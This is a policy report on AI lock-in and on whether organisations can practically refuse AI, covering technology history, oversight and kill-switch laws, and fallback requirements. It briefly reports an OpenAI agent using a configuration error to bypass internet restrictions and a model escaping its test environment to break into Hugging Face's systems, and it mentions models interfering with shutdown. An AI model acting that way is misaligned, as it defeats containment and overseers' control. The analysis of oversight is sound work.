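In September 2026 OpenAI withdrew AI systems from its own staff after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026) reported that the pause also covered evaluation and any use of those models with tools, such as software that lets them run code or search the web.

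OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, ending the pause after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this on 23 October and said it had tightened security and barred internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

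OpenAI paused training for eleven days despite a strong commercial reason to continue, so competition does not make every refusal impossible. But the pause was short, and OpenAI decided when to end it. The pause delayed a future product, whereas eleven days without a drafting system would leave the benefits office with a backlog of thousands of claims. Before resuming, OpenAI also used teams of AI agents to look for holes in its defences, so even making the models safe to restart depended partly on AI.

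### The cases compared

| Case | Time in use | Substitute available | Scope refused | Time taken | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | Since late 2024 | None on classified networks at first, several by September | One supplier | About seven months | Some data searches moved to Excel; overall loss unknown |
| Fable 5 | Three days | Older Claude models | Two new models | Hours; restored after about 18 days | The new models' extra abilities |
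| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About 15 months | GPT-5 | One model | Immediate; restored to subscribers within days | A familiar style |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Four months | Copilot, Claude, Bard | One product | Immediate; lasted about four weeks | No significant fall in developers' overall output; fewer issues closed |
| OpenAI's own models | Varied | Less capable models | Training, evaluation and tool use | Lasted 11 days | Training and research time |

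The withdrawals that took hours involved a product that was new or had a ready substitute, while the slow one involved a product that had been built into other software. This fits the account of how dependence builds up, but five cases are too few to separate the causes. The Pentagon had used Claude for longer than most of the others had used their products, had stricter security rules, was fighting a war and had staff who hoped for a reversal. Any of these could explain much of the seven months.

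The cases are also a biased sample. An organisation that knows it cannot manage without its AI system is unlikely to switch it off, so it rarely appears in a list of withdrawals. Most of those that do appear were able to refuse the system, or a government or supplier decided for them, so the list cannot show how common dependence is.

None of the five cases involved an organisation giving up AI for a whole task after cutting the staff who used to do it, which is what the benefits office would have to do. Evidence on that kind of refusal has to come from older technologies or deliberate tests.

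## What do earlier technologies show about lock-in and escape from it?

People have been trying to leave older technologies for much longer than they have been trying to leave AI. Some, such as Britain's undersized coal wagons, survived for decades after engineers knew of something better. Others, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, have almost disappeared. Economists study these histories as examples of path dependence, in which earlier choices, including accidental ones, limit later ones.

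### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the standard model of lock-in. People arrive one at a time, choose a technology and keep it. Each person's payoff is the technology's merit plus a bonus for every earlier adopter. The bonus might come from engineers learning how to improve the technology, or from the spare parts and trained workers that become available when many people use it.

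Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version. Half the adopters prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person values their favourite at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first everyone picks their favourite. But if A happens to get 21 adopters ahead, its lead adds 2.1 to its value, which outweighs the 2-point preference for B, so everyone chooses A from then on. On average, one technology gets this far ahead after 441 adopters, and it is equally likely to be A or B.

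Now suppose a better technology, C, arrives late. Everyone values C at 15 and A at 10, and both earn the usual bonus.

| Adopters A already has | Next person's payoff from A | Next person's payoff from C | Total subsidy before C can compete unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 40 | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 128 |
| 500 | 60 | 15 | 10,148 |

Once A has more than 50 adopters, C can no longer attract anyone without help, although everybody would be better off if everybody had chosen it. When A has 100 adopters, a government would have to pay the first person 5 to take C, the next 4.9, and so on for 50 people. When A has 500 adopters, the total subsidy is about 80 times as large. A small subsidy that stops early achieves nothing. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an early version of the model in which a large enough subsidy can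 cause the opposite problem by driving the dominant technology out altogether.

Lock-in is not inevitable even in this model. If the bonus levels off, perhaps because engineers have learned all they can, two technologies may share the market indefinitely. Some technologies also get worse with adoption. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites.

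### Can foresight prevent it?

Arthur also considered a technology, B, that starts out worse than its rival, A, but improves faster. A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. The first hundred people get a total of 1,495 from A, but would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

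The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody could profit by preventing this. If a company owned B, it could offer the first person a discount of 6, the second 5.7 and so on. After 20 people and discounts totalling 63, B would compete without further discounts, and the company could raise its price as B improved. Puffert accepts the logic but notes that it requires someone to own the technology and to know how good it will become. Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology, and people often have to choose before they know the payoffs.

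The objection applies fairly well to competition between AI suppliers, which own their products and can afford to sell them at a loss for a while, but poorly to refusing AI altogether. Nobody owns the practice of deciding benefit claims by hand, so no company will offer the benefits office a discount to keep doing it.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced it to Christopher Sholes, a printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, Americans had only about 5,000 of these machines, and competitors whose typewriters had no type bars soon offered a more sensible layout.

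Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout they expected to find in offices. David noticed that a manufacturer could rearrange its keys cheaply, but a typist had to retrain, so the manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. By 1905 even the main makers of machines without type bars were offering QWERTY.

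David thought the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on a rival layout and recovered the cost within ten days. August Dvorak and a colleague had patented that layout in 1932. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, Dvorak reported that 14 typists needed an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed and ended up 74% faster.

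In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They argued that the experiments behind claims of a large Dvorak advantage were unreliable, and cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at between 2% and 6%. Whether switching is worthwhile depends on the size of the advantage. If retraining takes 52 hours and makes a typist 74% faster, she recovers the time after about 70 hours of typing, or nine full working days. If it makes her 5% faster, she needs 1,040 hours, which is about two years for an office worker who types two hours a day.

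Puffert agrees with Liebowitz and Margolis that switching is not worth the cost. He still thinks history left people with a somewhat worse keyboard, and cites ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. Liebowitz and Margolis also never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won through typing lessons. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that the layout was designed deliberately and creatively. If so, its origin was less accidental than people often suppose, but that doesn't explain why it lasted.

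QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that markets get stuck with bad products. In a 2009 laboratory experiment quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of participants staying with an inferior product, and concluded that the danger was mostly in theorists' minds. But people in a laboratory haven't spent years learning one product or dismissed the staff who knew another.

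In their encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) distinguish three ways past choices can have lasting effects. The effects may be harmless, they may leave people with something they regret but could not have foreseen, or they may cause a loss that people could have avoided at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third as a market failure, and they found no proven example of it in private markets.

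This is a sensible test of whether a government should have intervened, but it does not show whether anyone can leave. The ministry may have acted reasonably on what it knew when it closed two benefits offices, but it still cannot do without AI.

### Systems that nobody can leave alone

Britain's coal wagons are stronger evidence of costly lock-in. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as too small in 1915, yet they stayed in use until the middle of the century. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. The investment would have returned about 24% a year to society as a whole.

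But collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate their owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The replacement came soon after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries in the late 1940s. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. An organisation can be in the railways' position with AI if one department would pay for a fallback and another would benefit from it.

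Lock-in is harder to judge when the alternative never got a proper trial. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, a design that engineers adapted from submarines. According to Puffert's summary of Robin Cowan's work (1990), governments rushed this design into civilian use to demonstrate peaceful nuclear power during the Cold War. Engineers then gained experience with it, which made it the rational choice for the next reactor. Cowan argued on scientific grounds that other designs might have been better with equal development, but nobody built enough of them to check. A country that stops developing non-AI ways of doing a task will have the same difficulty judging what those alternatives could have become.

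Gregory Unruh extended the idea from single products to whole economies. In *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000), he argued that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them keep each other in place, a combination he called a techno-institutional complex. In road transport, for example, the US government has put fuel-tax revenue into a fund for building highways since 1956. New highways encourage driving, which brings in more fuel tax. Engineers train for this system, companies and unions lobby for it, and voters buy houses they can reach only by car, so a better engine changes only one part of it.

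In a later article Unruh argued that the pressure to escape would probably have to come from outside the system. The fall in the price of solar panels gives his argument some support. From 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity, and its electricity customers covered the cost. This scheme and similar ones elsewhere created a large market while solar power was still expensive, and manufacturers became much more efficient. These schemes resemble the subsidy for technology C, which has to be large and last until C can compete. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so the escape is far from complete.

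### Infrastructure that became hard to refuse

The Global Positioning System (GPS) became essential partly because it was good and free. Its satellites guide drivers and ships, and provide precise time signals for telephone networks and electricity grids. In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System* (2019), a study sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research institute RTI International estimated that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. The figure could be 50% higher during spring planting, because many farmers steer their tractors by GPS.

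The estimate compares life during an outage with life now, so it counts the loss of conveniences as well as necessities. A driver who takes a longer route adds to the estimated cost but still has at least the minimum acceptable service. A reviewer judging whether the country could manage without GPS would need to separate such losses from failures in, for example, the emergency services.

The United States also dismantled part of its fallback for GPS. In 2010 it switched off Loran-C, a network of land-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft had used for navigation, because GPS had made it look redundant. In 2018 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for timing within two years, if Congress provided the money, but the department had not built one by then. The US Navy chose a cheaper response to its own dependence and resumed lessons in navigating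 by the stars after a gap of about a decade.

Many GPS receivers can now also use Europe's Galileo satellites or their Russian and Chinese equivalents, so a user can refuse GPS much more easily than satellite navigation as a whole. The other satellites may be little help in a severe solar storm or if someone jams all their frequencies.

A technology can also be hard to refuse for people who have never used it. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich defined a radical monopoly as the dominance of one type of product rather than one brand. He argued that cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles because the city had grown around them until walking and cycling were hardly practical. Having many makes of car to choose from did not help a resident who wanted to live without one.

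Suppose a bus company needs 100 passengers a day for each bus it runs per hour. It has 400 passengers and runs four buses an hour. When 100 of them buy cars, it cuts one bus. The longer wait persuades another 100 to drive, and it cuts a second. The remaining 200 passengers now have half as many buses, although they have not changed their habits or lost any skill. If shops then move to a site beside the motorway, even a frequent bus into town may not help these passengers reach them.

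Farmers who want to control pests partly with predatory insects can face a similar problem, according to research by Cowan and Gunby (1996) that Puffert describes. Pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields often makes this impossible, so one farmer can refuse chemicals only if the neighbours do too. The same could happen to a firm that wants to deal with its suppliers by telephone after all of them have replaced their staff with AI agents.

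Radical monopolies need not be permanent. Dutch cities were filling with cars in the 1960s, but after large protests in the 1970s the authorities spent decades building cycle paths and calming traffic. The Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. Individuals could not have achieved this by refusing to drive, because they needed the paths first.

### How people escaped

A group can sometimes leave a technology quickly if its members act together. American railways had six widely used track gauges by the 1870s, and freight often had to change trains where two gauges met. A railway that changed its gauge alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. In 1886 the southern railways agreed on a date and, in two days, moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track. They had spent months loosening spikes and adapting locomotives.

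By contrast, Spain has kept a broad gauge on most of its older network. Puffert gives an estimate of $5 billion for converting it, and notes that the mismatch became more costly as Spain's economy grew closer to the rest of Europe's. But Spain built its high-speed lines to the standard gauge, so the mismatch did not extend to them.

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, required almost every country to cooperate. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, industry lacked good substitutes for many uses. At first, the treaty required developed countries only to halve their consumption by the end of the century. Its members tightened the schedule as substitutes appeared, and production for most uses ended in developed countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

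Rich countries set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. Where there was still no safe replacement, as in some asthma inhalers, members could apply for temporary exemptions. Replacing CFCs created another problem, because many of the replacement gases are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed to reduce those too.

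Britain and the United States both ordered telephone companies to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that they considered a security risk. In July 2020 the British government gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove it from their 5G networks. Ministers estimated that that year's restrictions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The operators had to pay, but over seven years they could replace much of the equipment when it was due for renewal anyway. Even so, the government later postponed an interim deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the core of the network, from January to December 2023.

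In the United States, many of the affected companies were small rural operators that had chosen Huawei because it was cheap. Substitutes from Nokia and Ericsson were always available, but Congress provided only $1.9 billion to reimburse the companies for work that the Federal Communications Commission calculated would cost about $5 billion. The Commission could promise only about 40 cents for each dollar of approved cost, and many operators asked for more time. Congress authorised the remaining $3 billion in December 2024, more than four years after it had passed the law.

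Germany's nuclear exit was slow and expensive. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government closed eight reactors almost immediately and gave the other nine until 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the closures up to 2017 cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and most of the cost came from deaths from air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel.

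Germany kept its electricity supply, so by the narrowest standard its fallback worked. But the harm fell largely on people who breathed the smoke, many of whom had no part in the decision. The estimate of that harm depends on the value researchers put on a lost life and on what they think Germany would otherwise have done. The fallback was also vulnerable to the loss of Russian gas. When Russia cut supplies in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors running until April 2023.

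Amish communities in North America try to avoid dependence before it starts. The few dozen families in a local church district agree on rules for daily life, called the Ordnung, and decide together which technologies to accept. Many districts watch how a new device affects family and community life before they settle on a rule. Some ban telephones from the house but allow a shared one in a shed, so that members can call a doctor but calls don't interrupt meals.

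Because the whole district refuses cars, its members live within a buggy ride of neighbours, schools and churches, and so avoid much of the disadvantage that a lone family without a car would face. But they have less individual freedom, since a baptised member who insists on owning a car may lose the company of friends and relatives. Many Amish also depend on outsiders, hiring drivers for long journeys and using modern hospitals, so their way of life does not show that a whole country could manage without cars or modern hospitals.

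### What made escape possible

| What people left | Substitute | Who coordinated | Time | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad gauge in the southern US | A gauge that matched their neighbours' closely | The railways | Months to prepare, two days to convert | The railways |
| CFCs | Other chemicals, many of them developed during the phase-out | Governments, by treaty | 9 years in rich countries, 23 in poorer ones | Industry and its customers, with aid for poorer countries |
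| Huawei in British 5G | Nokia and Ericsson | The government | 7 years allowed | The operators |
| Huawei in small US networks | Nokia and Ericsson | Congress and the regulator | 1 year allowed for each operator, then extensions | The government, at first only in part |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Coal, imports and renewables | The government | 12 years | Mostly people exposed to pollution |

A substitute was necessary for escape in all five cases, but it did not have to be ready at the start. The CFC deadlines gave chemical companies a reason to develop one. Having a substitute was also not enough by itself. Modern coal wagons existed for decades while nobody had both the power and the incentive to introduce them, and Nokia equipment was available to rural American operators, but they could not afford it.

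Long deadlines spread the cost, as they did for British telephone companies. But governments tend to allow more time when leaving is harder, so we can't infer that more time always helps. A distant deadline also gives opponents years to reverse the decision. Germany, for example, extended its reactors' lives in 2010 before changing course after Fukushima. Interim targets, like those in the Montreal Protocol, make it harder to put off the work.

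In each case people replaced one way of providing a service but kept the service, so they still had trains, refrigerators, telephones and electricity. This is closer to changing an AI supplier, as the Pentagon did, than to giving up AI for a whole task. The Amish did give up some things altogether, but mostly before they had come to need them.

### Where the parallel with AI is weak

AI companies replace their models within months, whereas a power station may run for forty years. An organisation that dislikes its model will therefore soon get a chance to reconsider. One interface can also work with several models. Lock-in to a single AI product should therefore be weaker than lock-in to a railway gauge or a reactor design.

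But rapid replacement does not end every kind of lock-in. None of the railways' track or rolling stock from the 1830s is still in service, as Puffert notes, but the gauge has survived because each new part had to fit the old ones. The benefits office could likewise change its model every six months and still be unable to work without one. A common interface may even strengthen the office's dependence on AI in general. In Arthur's terms, each new user then adds to the advantage of AI as a whole over working without it.

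Dependence on AI can also build up faster than dependence on infrastructure. Cities took decades to grow around the car, but the benefits office lost its fallback in three years. Most of the escapes described above took more than three years. A country that waits to see how AI affects an essential service before planning an exit may need longer to leave than it took to become dependent.

AI could make lock-in easier to escape in a way that no earlier technology could, because it can do some of the work of switching. An AI system can rewrite software for a rival product, convert old records and draft training material for new caseworkers. This would help less with a return to working without AI, where the main cost is salaries.

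Someone also has to decide whether leaving a technology is worthwhile, estimate the cost, plan the steps and check whether the fallback is good enough. Railway engineers could do all this from their own knowledge, but an organisation that has handed its analysis and planning to AI might have to ask the system to plan its own removal. If the organisation is leaving because the system's judgement is unreliable, the plan will be unreliable too. A second AI system is little help if nobody still has the skills to judge between the two. The staff whom an organisation most needs to keep in practice may therefore be the few who could plan its exit, even if they do not process claims themselves.

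## Do laws on human oversight and shutdown make refusal usable?

Most laws and bills on human control of AI either give someone the authority to refuse a system or require a technical means of stopping it, but few require a fallback. The benefits office already has the authority to stop its drafting system and a working switch, so a law that required only those would change nothing there. Each rule can be tested by asking whether an organisation could comply in full and still be unable to refuse.

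### Authority to refuse

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide on welfare benefits and many in medical devices. Under Article 14(4), suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can decide not to use them in a particular case, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

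These duties were meant to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The benefits office could comply with all of this. Its caseworkers know benefit law and may reject any draft, and the supplier could add a stop button. Article 14 requires the button to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, but this requirement covers only the software. If a caseworker pressed it, 3,000 claims a week would still arrive for staff who can decide 300. A regulator might argue that "support" in Article 26 includes enough colleagues and time, but the article sets no staffing level or minimum service.

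Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Where the basis is contract or consent, the person has the right to demand human intervention and to contest the decision.

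An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by separating the automated assessment from the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to decide on loans. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA replied that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign the decision, but it concerned a score that one company supplied to another. The court did not decide whether the same applies when an office's own caseworker signs an AI draft after 12 minutes.

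A right to human review can fail if many people use it, as can the hospital's promise of a reading without AI. If 300 of the 3,000 weekly claimants asked a caseworker to decide their claim from scratch, the reviews would fill the working week of all 15 caseworkers.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank would then have less legal reason to keep staff who can make such decisions.

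### A technical means of stopping

American lawmakers proposed several shutdown laws in 2026. Two members of the U.S. Congress introduced the most detailed, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got out of its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company.

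The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offering them earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to stop the model producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, or a model's unintended behaviour killing at least ten people or causing $100 million of damage.

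A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, one day's maximum penalty is about two weeks' revenue. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

The bill mentions fallbacks only as something for the Secretary to "consider" when writing the detailed rules. The Secretary must consider a list of graded measures, including "transitioning an operation dependent on such technology to a backup system" or to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Neither provision requires anyone to have a backup. In an emergency, the company would only have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them.

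An earlier version was enough for most customers when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. But if the order covered every version, even compulsory backups at the developer would not help the benefits office, because a developer cannot keep spare caseworkers for its customers. The bill is also mainly about systems that get out of control. A drafting system that obeyed every instruction but wrongly rejected one claim in twenty would probably not trigger an order unless the losses reached $100 million.

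Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let companies decide whether to use the kill switch. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected, which blocked the request (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The Senate did not vote the bill down. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House.

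The Frontier Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An order that only stopped development would leave existing models running, so customers would have less need for a fallback. Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027.

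California has gone further in planning a shutdown power but has not created one. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order did not require companies to install anything.

The review's report, published in November, recommended that developers of large AI systems show that they can shut those systems down. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. This could spare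 customers some disruption, for instance if disabling one feature was enough. But if only a full shutdown would remove the threat, it would still be necessary even if customers had no fallback.

The recommendations are not binding. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Newsom said on 1 December he would issue another order to help state agencies prepare for laws the legislature had not yet passed. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) quotes a legislative expert who expected lawmakers to take up AI regulation only in January, when Becerra takes office.

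The British government rejected a call from members of Parliament for a statutory power to shut AI down in an emergency. According to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that it "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model or closing infrastructure would not stop someone developing and hosting the same model elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that a shutdown switch in one country would do little to protect that country.

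This objection is separate from dependence, because a country whose hospitals and offices could all work without AI would still be exposed to models abroad. It is strong if the aim is to stop a hostile group from using a model, but weak if the aim is to stop a faulty system from harming people who use a British service. If a hospital's software is missing tumours, its patients benefit from switching it off even if the same software still runs in another country.

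### Stopping a system that other people rely on

A shutdown law lets one company or official refuse a system on behalf of everyone who uses it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that a shutdown could disrupt customers' work overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects small companies to suffer most, because they have less money to spread across several models. A security specialist quoted by Computer Weekly asks what happens when a false alarm shuts down something critical, and adds that criminals could try to steal the switch or fake a shutdown order.

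Customers may not be able to stop their own systems either. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, cited by ITPro, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security products, so it has an interest in a worrying result.

Officials who hold a shutdown power have to think about those customers. Suppose a fault appears in a model that drafts reports for 50 hospitals. Without it, each hospital would leave 60 urgent scans unread every day. A shutdown order would leave 3,000 urgent scans unread every day, so an official might reasonably wait for more evidence, even though the law is clear and the switch works. If 40 of the hospitals had enough radiologists to manage without the model, the number would fall to 600, and the official could act sooner. A shutdown power is therefore more usable when the organisations it affects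 have fallbacks, even if the law creating the power doesn't mention fallbacks.

### Rules that mention a fallback

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly and completely. Developers would also have had to consider, where appropriate, the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could have complied by considering the risk without reducing it. It might also have known little about the risk, because a company that sells a model to thousands of customers rarely knows which of them have kept enough staff to work without it.

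Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits government restrictions on computing, but it also regulates organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure. The bill as introduced would have required them to be able to disable the AI system and return to human control within a reasonable time. The final law instead requires a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. An electricity company could write such a policy without having enough engineers to run the grid by hand.

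The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, comes closest to ensuring that firms can refuse in practice. A firm that buys a technology service for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy and be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move the work to another supplier or in-house, and test the plan sufficiently.

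These duties cover most of the working definition of practical refusal, including continued service and a fallback, but only for one scope, leaving a supplier. A bank could replace 200 loan officers with one company's model, successfully test a move to another company's model, and satisfy DORA's exit rules. It could still have nobody to assess loans if a court banned automated lending decisions. The exit rules also don't apply to a model the bank built itself, although DORA has separate rules on keeping the business running when technology fails.

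How much DORA achieves for AI also depends on enforcement. The word "sufficiently" could allow a light test, and the Financial Stability Board found little sign that authorities were checking closely.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it secures | Could a body comply and still be unable to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authority to override, and a stop button | Yes, because it sets no staffing level |
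| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Human review of some automated decisions | Yes, if few people ask for review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | The developer's ability to stop a model | Yes, because customers need no fallback |
| California's recommendations | Not binding | A state power to order a shutdown | Yes, for the same reason |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A means of shutdown, and some thought about disruption | Yes, because thinking about disruption is enough |
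| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force | A written risk policy for infrastructure | Yes, if the policy exists only on paper |
| DORA | In force | A tested exit from an outside supplier | Not easily for one supplier, but yes for AI as a whole |

### Should the law require a fallback?

The main argument for a legal duty to keep a fallback is that organisations have too little reason to keep one by choice. A duty on every firm would stop those without reserve staff from undercutting the rest. The people who decide to drop a fallback are also often not the ones harmed by its absence. For example, when the benefits office falls behind, claimants wait for their money, but the ministry has already spent what it saved by dropping the fallback.

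A strict duty could be very expensive. Requiring the benefits office to match its present output without AI would use up the whole £5.4 million a year that the ministry saves in salaries, leaving little reason to buy the system. A minimum of 1,200 claims a week would cost £1.8 million. A minimum of 300 would cost almost nothing, but it would also change almost nothing because the present staff can already decide that many by hand. Most of the argument over cost is therefore about who sets the minimum and how high.

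The burden would also be heavier for small firms. A large bank can spread the cost of a second system and an annual exercise over millions of customers, while a small firm might have to give up AI or leave the market. DORA partly allows for this by adjusting its testing requirements to a firm's size and risk.

Delay can harm people too. In the hospital example, recruiting radiologists takes nine months, so a law that made a new hospital hire a full reserve before using AI would deprive patients of the system for that time. The Tanzanian clinics that use AI to look for tuberculosis may have no radiologist to hire. If the law allowed AI only where people could take over, these clinics would have to stop reading X-rays.

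A fallback may also be less safe than the AI system. Suppose the hospital has kept enough radiologists to read its 300 urgent scans a day, and one scan in fifty shows a tumour, or 42 a week. The radiologists miss 5% of these tumours with AI (about two a week) and 10% without it (about four). A week-long exercise without AI every year would then lead to about two more missed tumours a year.

That harm has to be weighed against the benefit of being able to stop a faulty system sooner. If a faulty update caused the hospital to miss one tumour in five, it would miss about eight a week with the system and four without it. The exercise would make up for its harm if, on average, it let the hospital stop a faulty system half a week sooner each year. If serious faults come only once in twenty years, the hospital would have to stop the system ten weeks sooner each time, and the exercise looks much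 harder to justify.

These objections count against a duty to match AI's full output everywhere, but much less against a narrower one. The law could require a fallback only from organisations that provide an essential service and are about to dismantle a working non-AI version of it. The Tanzanian clinics would be exempt, because they had no non-AI version to dismantle. Before closing two benefits offices, the ministry would have to show how it would decide the most urgent claims without AI. At that point it still employed the caseworkers, so it could meet the duty by keeping some of them.

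A regulator should set or approve the minimum service, because an organisation that wants to avoid the cost has a reason to set it too low. The regulator would also need to see the fallback working, because a duty to have a written plan would mostly produce paperwork rather than a working fallback. The benefits office could write such a plan in an afternoon by promising to recruit 135 caseworkers.

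## What can a reviewer learn from records, contracts and staffing?

A reviewer can do much of the work of testing refusal without shutting down the AI system. Examining contracts, staff records and logs and running a few small tests costs far less than a shutdown and puts nobody's service at risk.

Several regulators have published methods for a narrower question, whether the people who check automated decisions have any real influence over them. The Dutch data-protection authority, for example, offers organisations questions about people, technology, design, process and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The eight steps below adapt such methods where they fit. Steps 1, 3 and 5, the order of the steps and all the calculations are this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator has endorsed the sequence.

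### 1. Set the terms

Before looking at any evidence, the reviewer writes down who would refuse the AI, which uses they would refuse, how quickly they must be able to stop, and the minimum acceptable service, because the answer depends on all four. In the invented benefits office, the ministry wants to be able to stop all use of AI to draft decisions immediately. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 weekly claims are urgent because the claimants have no money for food or rent. The minimum is then 1,000 decisions a week. The reviewer also needs an error limit, say 5%, because the office could otherwise reach 1,000 by guessing.

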